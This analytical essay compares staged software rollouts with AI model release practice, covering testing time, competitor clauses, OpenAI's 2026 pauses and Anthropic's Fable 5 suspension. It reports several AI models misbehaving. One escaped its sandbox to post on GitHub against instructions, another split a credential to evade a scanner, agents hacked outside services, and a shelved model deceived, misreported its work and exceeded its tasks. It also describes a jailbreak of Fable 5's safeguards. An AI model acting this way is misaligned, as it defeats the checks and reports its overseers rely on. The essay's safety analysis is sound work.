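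The reply is strongest when the new model is also safer. In OpenAI's own cyber jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Until Astra was released, the public had a model that complied with such requests almost five times as often. However, Astra is also much better at hacking, so each successful jailbreak could do more damage. Releasing a safer model also helps less if the old one stays available, because attackers can use whichever is easier to jailbreak.

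These losses to users are real, but a competitor's plans don't increase them, because an update is worth the same whether or not the competitor launches on Thursday. If it does launch, users may even lose less by waiting, because they can use its model in the meantime.

### Faults that appear only in use

OpenAI also argues for *iterative deployment*, which means releasing a model to some people, learning from what goes wrong, and widening access. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for long periods. During limited, monitored use inside the company, it behaved in ways existing tests had not captured.

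In one evaluation, the model had instructions to post its results only on Slack, but the public benchmark it was working on had instructions to post them on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a hole in its *sandbox*, the closed environment meant to limit its access, and posted to GitHub. In another case, a scanner blocked it from using a login credential. It split the credential into two disguised pieces and rejoined them while its program was running, so that the scanner could not detect the whole credential.

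OpenAI paused access and built new tests from these failures. It trained the model to retain instructions better during long tasks and added a monitor that checks the whole sequence of actions rather than each action alone. When engineers replayed a small set of earlier tasks, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behavior, and OpenAI judged the behavior that the safeguards missed to be minor. It then restored limited access.

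This is good evidence that laboratory tests miss faults, but it supports a canary release more than an early launch. The users were OpenAI's own staff, and the company could withdraw the model at any time. Releasing it to everyone would probably have revealed the same faults but affected many more people. Even the small release had effects that OpenAI couldn't undo. The company quickly closed the GitHub post, but other people had already seen the method, and six later record-setting entries cited it.

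### Testing time at OpenAI

The best-known evidence that competition shortens testing is a Financial Times story from April 2025. According to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025), the newspaper found that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that testers had six months for GPT-4 in 2023 but now sometimes had less than a week. One tester said, "This is when we should be more cautious, not less".

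When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the story, OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to the company's newly updated safety policy. That policy offers a partial defense because it relies on "scalable evaluations", and software can run some checks in a day that would take people weeks. A company that releases more models, with smaller changes between them, might also reasonably spend less time on each.

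The story is therefore stronger evidence that testers had less time than that testing got worse. Competition is a likely cause of the shorter schedule, but not the only possible one. More time doesn't help if the tests leave something out, as they did two weeks later with the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users. But the testers knew the work, and at least one of them thought the new schedule was unsafe.

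### Clauses about rivals

OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, sets the safeguards that a model needs once it has certain dangerous abilities. Since April 2025 it has included a clause on competitors. If another leading developer releases "a high-risk system without comparable safeguards", OpenAI "may adjust" its own requirements. It promises to take four precautions:

- confirm rigorously that the risks have actually changed
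- acknowledge the adjustment publicly
- assess that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's

A rival launching first doesn't trigger this clause by itself, because the rival's system must also be dangerous and poorly protected. The clause has some logic, because OpenAI's filters prevent less harm once attackers can get the same help elsewhere. But if every developer adopted it, each could lower its safeguards to just above those of the least careful one. OpenAI would also decide for itself whether the clause applied, while losing customers to the rival.

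Anthropic went further in February 2026. It had earlier said its policy required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures couldn't keep up. PC Gamer quotes this commitment and reports that version 3.0 no longer includes it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) instead has sections on a safety roadmap and on risk reports with external review, and an appendix titled "Commitments Related to Competitors", which Anthropic kept in version 3.4, effective in July. Anthropic (2026) said in its announcement of version 3.0 that it wanted to make its decisions more transparent and accountable.

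*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, gives the company's main reason. If Anthropic slowed down to build safeguards and others didn't, less responsible developers could take the lead, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. The old policy also gave the company a reason not to declare a model dangerous, because doing so could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause.

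This is a better argument than the fear of losing customers, because it is about harm that delay could do to the public. The amount of harm depends on how likely a delay is to change which developer leads, and on how much less careful the new leader would be. A long halt in training might change who leads, but a two-hour trial of a new system prompt almost certainly wouldn't. The reasoning behind Anthropic's policy therefore gives developers little justification for skipping the trial of an update.

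### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI delayed its own work several times in 2026, which is the main evidence that competitive pressure doesn't always prevent delays. Fortune (2026) reports that in July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked five services, including Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI then paused some *reinforcement learning*, a form of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from scores. It later made three more decisions to delay work.

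| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's decision | What prompted it | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 20 July | Pause reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | The July hacking incident | Resumed after two weeks, but a large run waited until 28 August |
| 7 August | Allow Astra to run only in more secure research systems | Early evidence of critical hacking ability | Many Astra workloads were still on hold on 18 August |
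| 20 September | Pause training of its most capable models | A research model got limited internet access | Resumed on 1 October |
| 28 September | Shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Poor results in internal safety tests | OpenAI confirmed it would not release the model |

Both training pauses followed incidents. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also cites the early evidence about Astra as a reason for slowing down, but the company had stopped some work immediately after the hacking. The 7 August restrictions came before any known attack by Astra, which was not involved in the July incident.

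OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a developer acting before users came to harm. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and tended to go beyond its authorized tasks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar". According to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*, the company announced the decision one day before its annual developers' conference, when a new model would have been most useful to it.

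But OpenAI made that decision after two months of incidents and public scrutiny, so it might have acted differently in a quieter year. It also had other products to sell, including GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which it had launched the week before, while training of its most capable models was paused.

A pause can also disrupt research less than it seems to. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) shows that in the week after the 7 August restrictions, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models in reinforcement learning fell by 59.2%. Work on other models took up about 85% of the drop, so the total barely changed. However, OpenAI reports that the restrictions brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the model activity it covers.

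The September pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its own defenses. The agents found ways to escape their sandboxes and reach the internet, and OpenAI fixed these weaknesses before resuming training. This work gave the pause a purpose and a test for when to end it, which a fixed number of days would not have done.

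During the exercise, OpenAI's agents also found a hole in Brotli, a widely used tool for compressing data. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that Brotli's programmers had corrected the cause in the source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security flaw, but had not released a new version. Nobody had a reason to hurry the release, so people who used the released version stayed vulnerable for months.

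### Whether any rule sets a minimum

None of the main US measures adopted by late November 2026 appears to require a minimum testing period before an AI model's release. In June, a presidential order created a 30-day window for government agencies to review models with strong hacking abilities. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) explains that participation is voluntary and that the government can't block a launch.

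The White House accord of 29 September, which six AI companies signed, is also voluntary. The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* describes commitments to internal controls, an internal team that checks them, outside audits and oversight by a board committee, but no detailed standards for what auditors must test. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Bills in Congress would require evaluations before release, but they have not yet become law, according to Tam in *United States*.

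The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that the bill would let a federal judge suspend a model only over an imminent threat of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or severe injury to more than 50 people. Such a rule might stop a catastrophic release, but it wouldn't give testers more time before an ordinary one.

Developers might prefer to agree on a common waiting period, since none of them would then lose customers by testing longer. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down until safety research catches up. His call and the policy Anthropic had adopted in February both assume that slowing down works best when everyone does it. But Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that US antitrust law could treat such a deal as an agreement between competitors to restrict output,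 so companies may need the government's involvement or a new legal exemption.

In November, annawang (2026) made a more specific proposal in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*. A developer would give an auditor a *hash*, a short fingerprint of a model's exact weights, then wait at least ten days before using that version internally for anything except safety testing. The period might later rise to 90 days, because some faults in more capable models take longer to appear. Training could continue during the wait, partly because blocking it would encourage developers to submit fewer versions for testing.

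Under the proposal, launch pressure, such as a rival's launch, wouldn't count as an emergency. In an emergency, such as when a harmful model is already causing damage and the developer has trained a patched one, the auditor could allow early use of one named version for that incident only. The developer couldn't grant itself this exemption, and a legislature or standards body would then confirm or revoke the auditor's decision.

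A minimum number of days is easy to check, but a developer could run weak tests until the time is up. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* favors requiring structured safety documentation before a company continues any large reinforcement learning run. This rule focuses on the quality of the evidence, but the people writing the documents may be under the same pressure to finish. Using both rules would address more of these weaknesses, with an outsider judging the evidence and a minimum wait so nobody can rush the judgment.

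### How to tell competition from misuse

A developer that skips a trial can usually say that it was protecting users, and outsiders have little way to check. Its release logs could show whether this is true. If the developer is responding to misuse, trials should get shorter after a jailbreak becomes public, mainly for the fixes that address it, whereas competitive pressure should also shorten trials around a rival's launch, even for updates that fix no vulnerability.

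Suppose a developer normally tests routine prompt changes on a small group for five days, but cuts this to one day in the week after a rival's launch. If reports of abuse stayed level, competition would be the more likely reason for the shorter test. Researchers would need to compare the same type of change at the same company, because a rival's launch may also bring new jailbreaks that work on several models.

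None of the eight faulty model changes described earlier was an urgent fix, which is evidence against misuse being the usual reason for haste. But these are only the failures that became public, and they don't show that competition was the reason instead.

It would also help to know how often a failed test moves a launch date. One did for GPT-6.1 Astra, but companies rarely announce that a launch date stayed the same after a failed test. The outside auditors promised in the White House accord could count both kinds of case if companies gave them the planned launch dates, the test results and the reason recorded for each skipped stage.

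## Acting at once without changing every copy

A supplier has less reason to skip a trial if it takes only minutes, or if something else protects users in the meantime. Since 2024, CrowdStrike, Microsoft and Cloudflare have rebuilt parts of their release systems to make trials fast and to protect users during them. Nearly all the evidence that the new systems work comes from the companies themselves.

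### Trials that last minutes

CrowdStrike was releasing new detection content in rings less than three weeks after its July 2024 crash, according to its *Executive Summary* (2024). CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025) describes the automated system that followed, which moves each content update from ring to ring based on a few measures of the machines' health. Customers can set a different schedule for each group of machines, or pin a machine to one version of the content. Pinning keeps out bad updates but also new protection.

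A rollout stage can be very short and still catch faults that crash machines. Suppose a canary group has 10,000 machines, and each normally crashes about once in 1,000 days. The group would average about 0.035 crashes in five minutes. An alarm that goes off at three crashes in that time would give a false warning about once in 150,000 updates, or once in 40 years at ten updates a day. If an update crashes one machine in 1,000 when it loads, about ten canary machines will crash, and the alarm will go off 99.7% of the time. Crashes from other causes can come in clusters, so the alarm should also compare the canary group with machines that don't have the update.

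Shortening the stages removes most of the exposure. If the supplier in the million-machine example spent five minutes each at 1%, 10% and 50% of the fleet, total exposure would be about 199,000 machine-hours, compared with 14.76 million on the original schedule.

Microsoft now requires members of its Virus Initiative, a program for companies that make security software for Windows, to release updates gradually, in rings, and monitor the results, according to *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025). Companies that don't comply can't be partners and lose access to the systems that partners use, Microsoft's David Weston said in CRN's *Microsoft OS Security Exec Is Working With Competitors To Improve Deployment Practices*. He said dozens had already met the requirements.

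Microsoft's announcement sets no minimum length for a stage, so a company could presumably comply with rings of a few minutes each. Such short rings would help with an urgent fix, but they could also end before the company's monitoring catches a problem. WatchGuard's *Microsoft AMDR*, which explains how that security company meets the requirements, describes four release channels and says that rollouts can be paused if the software fails to load properly. In a rollout that takes only minutes, an automatic halt would be safer than one that waits for a person.

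Cloudflare's new system does halt a rollout automatically. Its engineers could already release configuration changes gradually, but each team had to do much of the work itself, and many didn't. Cloudflare therefore built Snapstone, a shared tool that bundles a configuration change into a package, releases it in steps and reverses it if the network's health gets worse. Once someone recognizes that a type of change is dangerous, any team can add it to the tool.

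The same kind of staged release doesn't have to be slow. In one week of spring 2026, Cloudflare started more than 50 releases of the system that runs its customers' code, about one every three hours. New releases often started while earlier ones were still spreading. This overlap avoids the bottleneck created by Google's advice to run only one canary at a time, but if two changes reach the same servers close together, engineers may struggle to tell which one caused a fault.

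Cloudflare predicts that a file like the one that caused its November 2025 outage would now affect only a small percentage of traffic before its new system caught it. The company was also too confident after its 2019 outage, and it says only that "in most cases" internal changes no longer reach the whole network instantly. But the new system covers many more kinds of change than the 2019 reforms did, including both kinds that failed in 2025.

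### The most attacked machines first

A supplier can also choose which machines wait for the fix. Suppose attackers would breach 200 unpatched machines an hour in a fleet of one million, and 180 of those are among the 50,000 machines that anyone can reach from the internet. As before, the fix has a one in 1,000 chance of crashing every machine that gets it, and a breach does as much harm as five crashes.

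| Who gets the fix at once | Expected crashes | Expected breaches | Total harm, in crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| A random 1%, with the rest an hour later | 10 | 198 | 1,000 |
| The 50,000 exposed machines, with the rest an hour later | 50 | 20 | 150 |

The exposed machines benefit from getting the fix at once, and they serve as the canary group for the rest. Cutting the wait from an hour to five minutes lowers the total further, to about 58.

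But these machines can be poor canaries because internet servers differ from office laptops. If half of all bad fixes crash only office machines, updating the exposed group first won't reveal those fixes, and the total for the hour-long version rises to about 600. Adding 10,000 randomly chosen office machines to the first group brings the total back down to about 134.

A crash on an exposed machine can also do more damage than one on a laptop. If a company's remote-access gateway fails, everyone working from home loses their connection. If each crash on an exposed machine does 20 times as much harm as a crash on a laptop, while the harm from a breach stays the same, a one-hour trial becomes slightly better than instant release even for the exposed machines. A company with two gateways can avoid the choice by updating one immediately and the other an hour later, though the second stays open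 to attack for that hour.

Companies usually order their releases by how much harm a failure would do instead. Cloudflare starts with its free customers and updates the most critical groups most slowly. Weber (2024), in *Microsoft Defender for Endpoint’s Safe Deployment Practices*, writes that updates to this security product go to Microsoft's internal devices first, and suggests that customers may update critical servers less often. This order makes sense for routine changes, but when attackers are already exploiting a vulnerability, it may leave the most attractive targets exposed the longest.

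### Rules that only watch

A filter can run in log-only mode, recording the requests it would have blocked so that engineers can check for harmless ones among them before turning on blocking. Cloudflare tests new firewall rules this way before customers get them. Its firewall runs a second rule set, which includes the new rules, alongside the one that protects customers.

Log-only mode tests a rule's decisions but doesn't make the rule safe to run. The rule that took down Cloudflare's network in 2019 was in log-only mode, but it still used up the network's processing power. The December 2025 error appeared when engineers switched the test rules off. A supplier can avoid both problems by copying an hour of real requests to separate machines and running the new rule there, where a freeze won't affect customers.

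A rule that only logs requests stops no attacks. For an urgent fix, a supplier could split the rule in two. The first rule would immediately block requests that exactly match the known attack, which few legitimate users would send. The second would run the broader pattern in log-only mode for an hour to see what else matches. This would protect customers from people copying the published attack, but not from anyone skilled enough to change it.

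### Content that a program can refuse

Both CrowdStrike's sensor and Cloudflare's bot detector failed because they received data they couldn't handle. Cloudflare's programs should now "fail stale", meaning that a program that can't read a new file keeps using the last good one. Engineers have decided in advance whether a program with no good file should "fail open", letting traffic through without the check, or "fail closed", blocking it. The bot detector fails open. Cloudflare judged that if these rules had been in place in November, the worst result would have been losing the detector's latest adjustments.

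CrowdStrike made a narrower repair first. On 25 July 2024, six days after the crash, it added a check that stops the sensor from reading past the end of its list of values, then began adding the check to older versions.

A machine that rejects an urgent fix and keeps the old version appears healthy but is still vulnerable. If 3% of a million machines reject a file, 30,000 stay open to attack without crashing, so the supplier has to count the machines running the new content as well as those that have failed. Failing open is also risky in a security product, because an attacker who learns how to make the filter fail can then get past it.

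Some bad content looks valid, too. The 2019 firewall rule was a properly written pattern, so no format check would have rejected it. A limit on each rule's processing time would have worked better.

Weber explains that Microsoft also limits the damage by sending Defender's threat data, which goes out several times a day, only to parts that run outside the kernel. A fault there is less likely to crash the whole computer. Defender's monthly software updates can change parts that run in the kernel. Weston warned CRN that a bad virus signature could still delete a file that Windows needs. He considers staged release more important because it limits the number of machines affected, whatever the fault is.

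Suppliers can also release urgent fixes sooner when their programs fail safely, because a bad fix does less harm. In the supplier's model, a one-hour trial was worthwhile as long as attackers breached fewer than 200 waiting machines per million each hour. If safe failure makes a bad fix only a tenth as harmful, that limit falls to 20.

### Going back and switching off

Withdrawing a bad file doesn't help a machine that can no longer start, as CrowdStrike's customers found in 2024. Some had to send technicians to oil rigs by helicopter. Microsoft's answer is *quick machine recovery*. After several failed starts, a Windows computer opens a small recovery system and checks Windows Update for a repair. Weston told CRN that Microsoft could have used this tool to delete CrowdStrike's faulty file remotely.

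The feature works only if the computer can connect to Windows Update and someone has already worked out the repair. Microsoft planned to turn it on by default for home computers but left the choice to administrators for business computers, although the 2024 crash mostly hit organizations. CrowdStrike has added its own tool that lets the sensor detect repeated crashes and switch to a safe mode automatically.

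A successful rollback still reopens the security hole. Suppose a fix crashes one machine in 1,000 because of an uncommon piece of hardware, while attackers are breaching 0.1% of unpatched machines an hour. Rolling back all one million machines would lead to about 1,000 breaches in the first hour, compared with about one if the supplier rolled back only the 1,000 machines with that hardware. The supplier can do this only if it knows which machines have the hardware, so it helps to collect that information beforehand.

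An off switch is faster than a rollback because it disables one feature and leaves the rest of the program alone. But using the switch also changes the fleet, and that change can be faulty. Cloudflare's kill switch had worked several times before it caused the December 2025 outage. Snapstone can now roll out that kind of setting in stages. Staging would have been right that day because the testing tool being switched off was not harming customers. But if a faulty rule is already blocking everyone's traffic, staging the switch prolongs the outage.

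Regular practice is the better protection for a switch that has to work at once. On 7 April 2026, more than 200 people at Cloudflare joined an emergency drill. The company had also given staff backup access to 18 important services, after earlier outages locked out people trying to fix them. Such a drill mainly tests people and their access. To catch an error like December's, engineers would also have to try each switch on a few servers, with every kind of rule it might need to disable.

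### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The most drastic temporary measure is to take a product out of service while engineers test the fix. Anthropic's suspension of Fable 5 in June 2026 is a recent example, although the company didn't choose it. Anthropic explains that the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5, after learning that Amazon's researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. The controls barred foreign nationals, wherever they were, from using either model. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

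*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that it received the order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June. Willison ran a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute, and the model stopped working for him at 9:59 p.m., less than five hours later. A developer can therefore withdraw a hosted model much faster than it can retrain a classifier.

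The order was lifted on 30 June, and users got Fable 5 back the next day. By then Anthropic had trained the new classifier against Amazon's technique. A US government testing center examined both the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

Users' losses depended on what they could use instead. Anthropic's other models stayed available, and Willison received an error message with an instruction to use Opus 4.8. People with simple tasks probably lost little, while those who needed Fable 5 for long or difficult work lost much more.

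The suspension may have taken very little from attackers, since Anthropic said that weaker models, including Opus 4.8, could do everything in Amazon's report. If so, only the chance that the technique would have unlocked something worse could justify the suspension. Anthropic said it had seen only a narrow bypass, essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws.

The repair also caused problems for users after the model came back, because the new classifier flagged more harmless coding requests. BridgeMind, a group that runs coding benchmarks, reported that Fable 5's debugging score had fallen from 86.2 to 25.9, and blamed the new safeguards for passing too many tasks to Opus 4.8. IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid'* notes that nobody had independently verified the scores. The size of the drop may partly reflect how BridgeMind scored tasks that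 Fable 5 didn't answer itself.

Later that year, Anthropic eased the restriction. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* claims that its newest cybersecurity safeguards wrongly block 60% fewer requests. The company attributes part of the improvement to a rule change that lets people use the model to find vulnerabilities, but not to write code that exploits them. Finding vulnerabilities was most of what Amazon's technique had achieved in June.

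A developer can often withdraw one ability and leave the rest. Jacobs, in *Anthropic's Fable 5 shutdown ends with tougher safeguards and federal approval*, reports that Anthropic had earlier sent certain risky prompts to a less advanced model as a stopgap. If the government had accepted that arrangement until the new classifier was ready, most users would have kept the model. But partial withdrawal can last a long time. Two months after launch, even with a narrower biology filter, Anthropic was still diverting questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design, so researchers couldn't use Fable 5 to develop drugs.

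### Measures for a model that doesn't crash

Automatic rollback needs a metric that changes when a release goes wrong. Cloudflare requires every team to define metrics for whether a release has succeeded, and the steps to take if it hasn't. For a web server, the error rate is an obvious choice, but a bad system prompt wouldn't raise it. An AI developer that copied Cloudflare's system without adding new metrics would have fast, automated rollout stages that nearly every bad update could pass.

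One useful measure for a safety classifier is the share of requests it blocks. Suppose the old classifier blocks 1% of conversations and a faulty new one blocks 2%. A trial with 5,000 conversations would take ten minutes at the rate used earlier for ChatGPT. Engineers would expect about 50 blocks from a healthy classifier and about 100 from the faulty one. An alarm set at 80 would catch the fault about 98% of the time and almost never go off by mistake. A person or a second model would still have to check a sample of the extra blocks.

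Log-only release suits classifiers particularly well. A developer can run the new classifier alongside the old one, let only the old one block requests, and compare their decisions. The developer can save more time by testing the new classifier on yesterday's conversations, though privacy rules may limit this. Some of Anthropic's business customers can use Fable 5.1 with *zero data retention*, meaning Anthropic doesn't keep their conversations, so a test on old conversations would leave them out.

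Testing new weights or a new system prompt this way is harder. The developer has to generate a second answer to each sampled request and pay for the extra computing. If the model can act on its own, the second copy's actions, such as sending emails or deleting files, have to be simulated, and after a few steps the simulation may no longer resemble what would have happened.

Safe failure also applies to AI systems, but in a different form. A program can reject a file with too many fields, but a harmful instruction in a system prompt is ordinary text, and the model will follow it. When a classifier breaks down or flags a request, though, the developer can pass the request to a weaker model instead of blocking it or letting it through, an option most firewalls lack. A user whose request was wrongly flagged then gets a somewhat worse answer instead of none.

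Fixing the most exposed copies first helps less with a hosted model, because every copy is equally easy to reach. The developer would instead have to choose which users get the fix first. It could apply a new filter first to accounts that have already tried to misuse the model, or to new accounts. This would stop some attackers with little inconvenience to established users, but others would buy or steal an older account.

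For a dangerous jailbreak, a developer could combine two of these measures. It would immediately send all requests resembling the jailbreak to a weaker model, accepting many mistakes, while testing a more precise classifier in log-only mode. Anthropic's plans for handling jailbreaks allow for the first step. In the most severe cases, such as an attack badly damaging power grids or banks, Anthropic promises to begin deploying preliminary measures as soon as it has confirmed the severity.

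The broad filter should have an expiry date, so that someone has to justify keeping it after the emergency. Developers also need to check in advance that the weaker model can't give attackers the same help.
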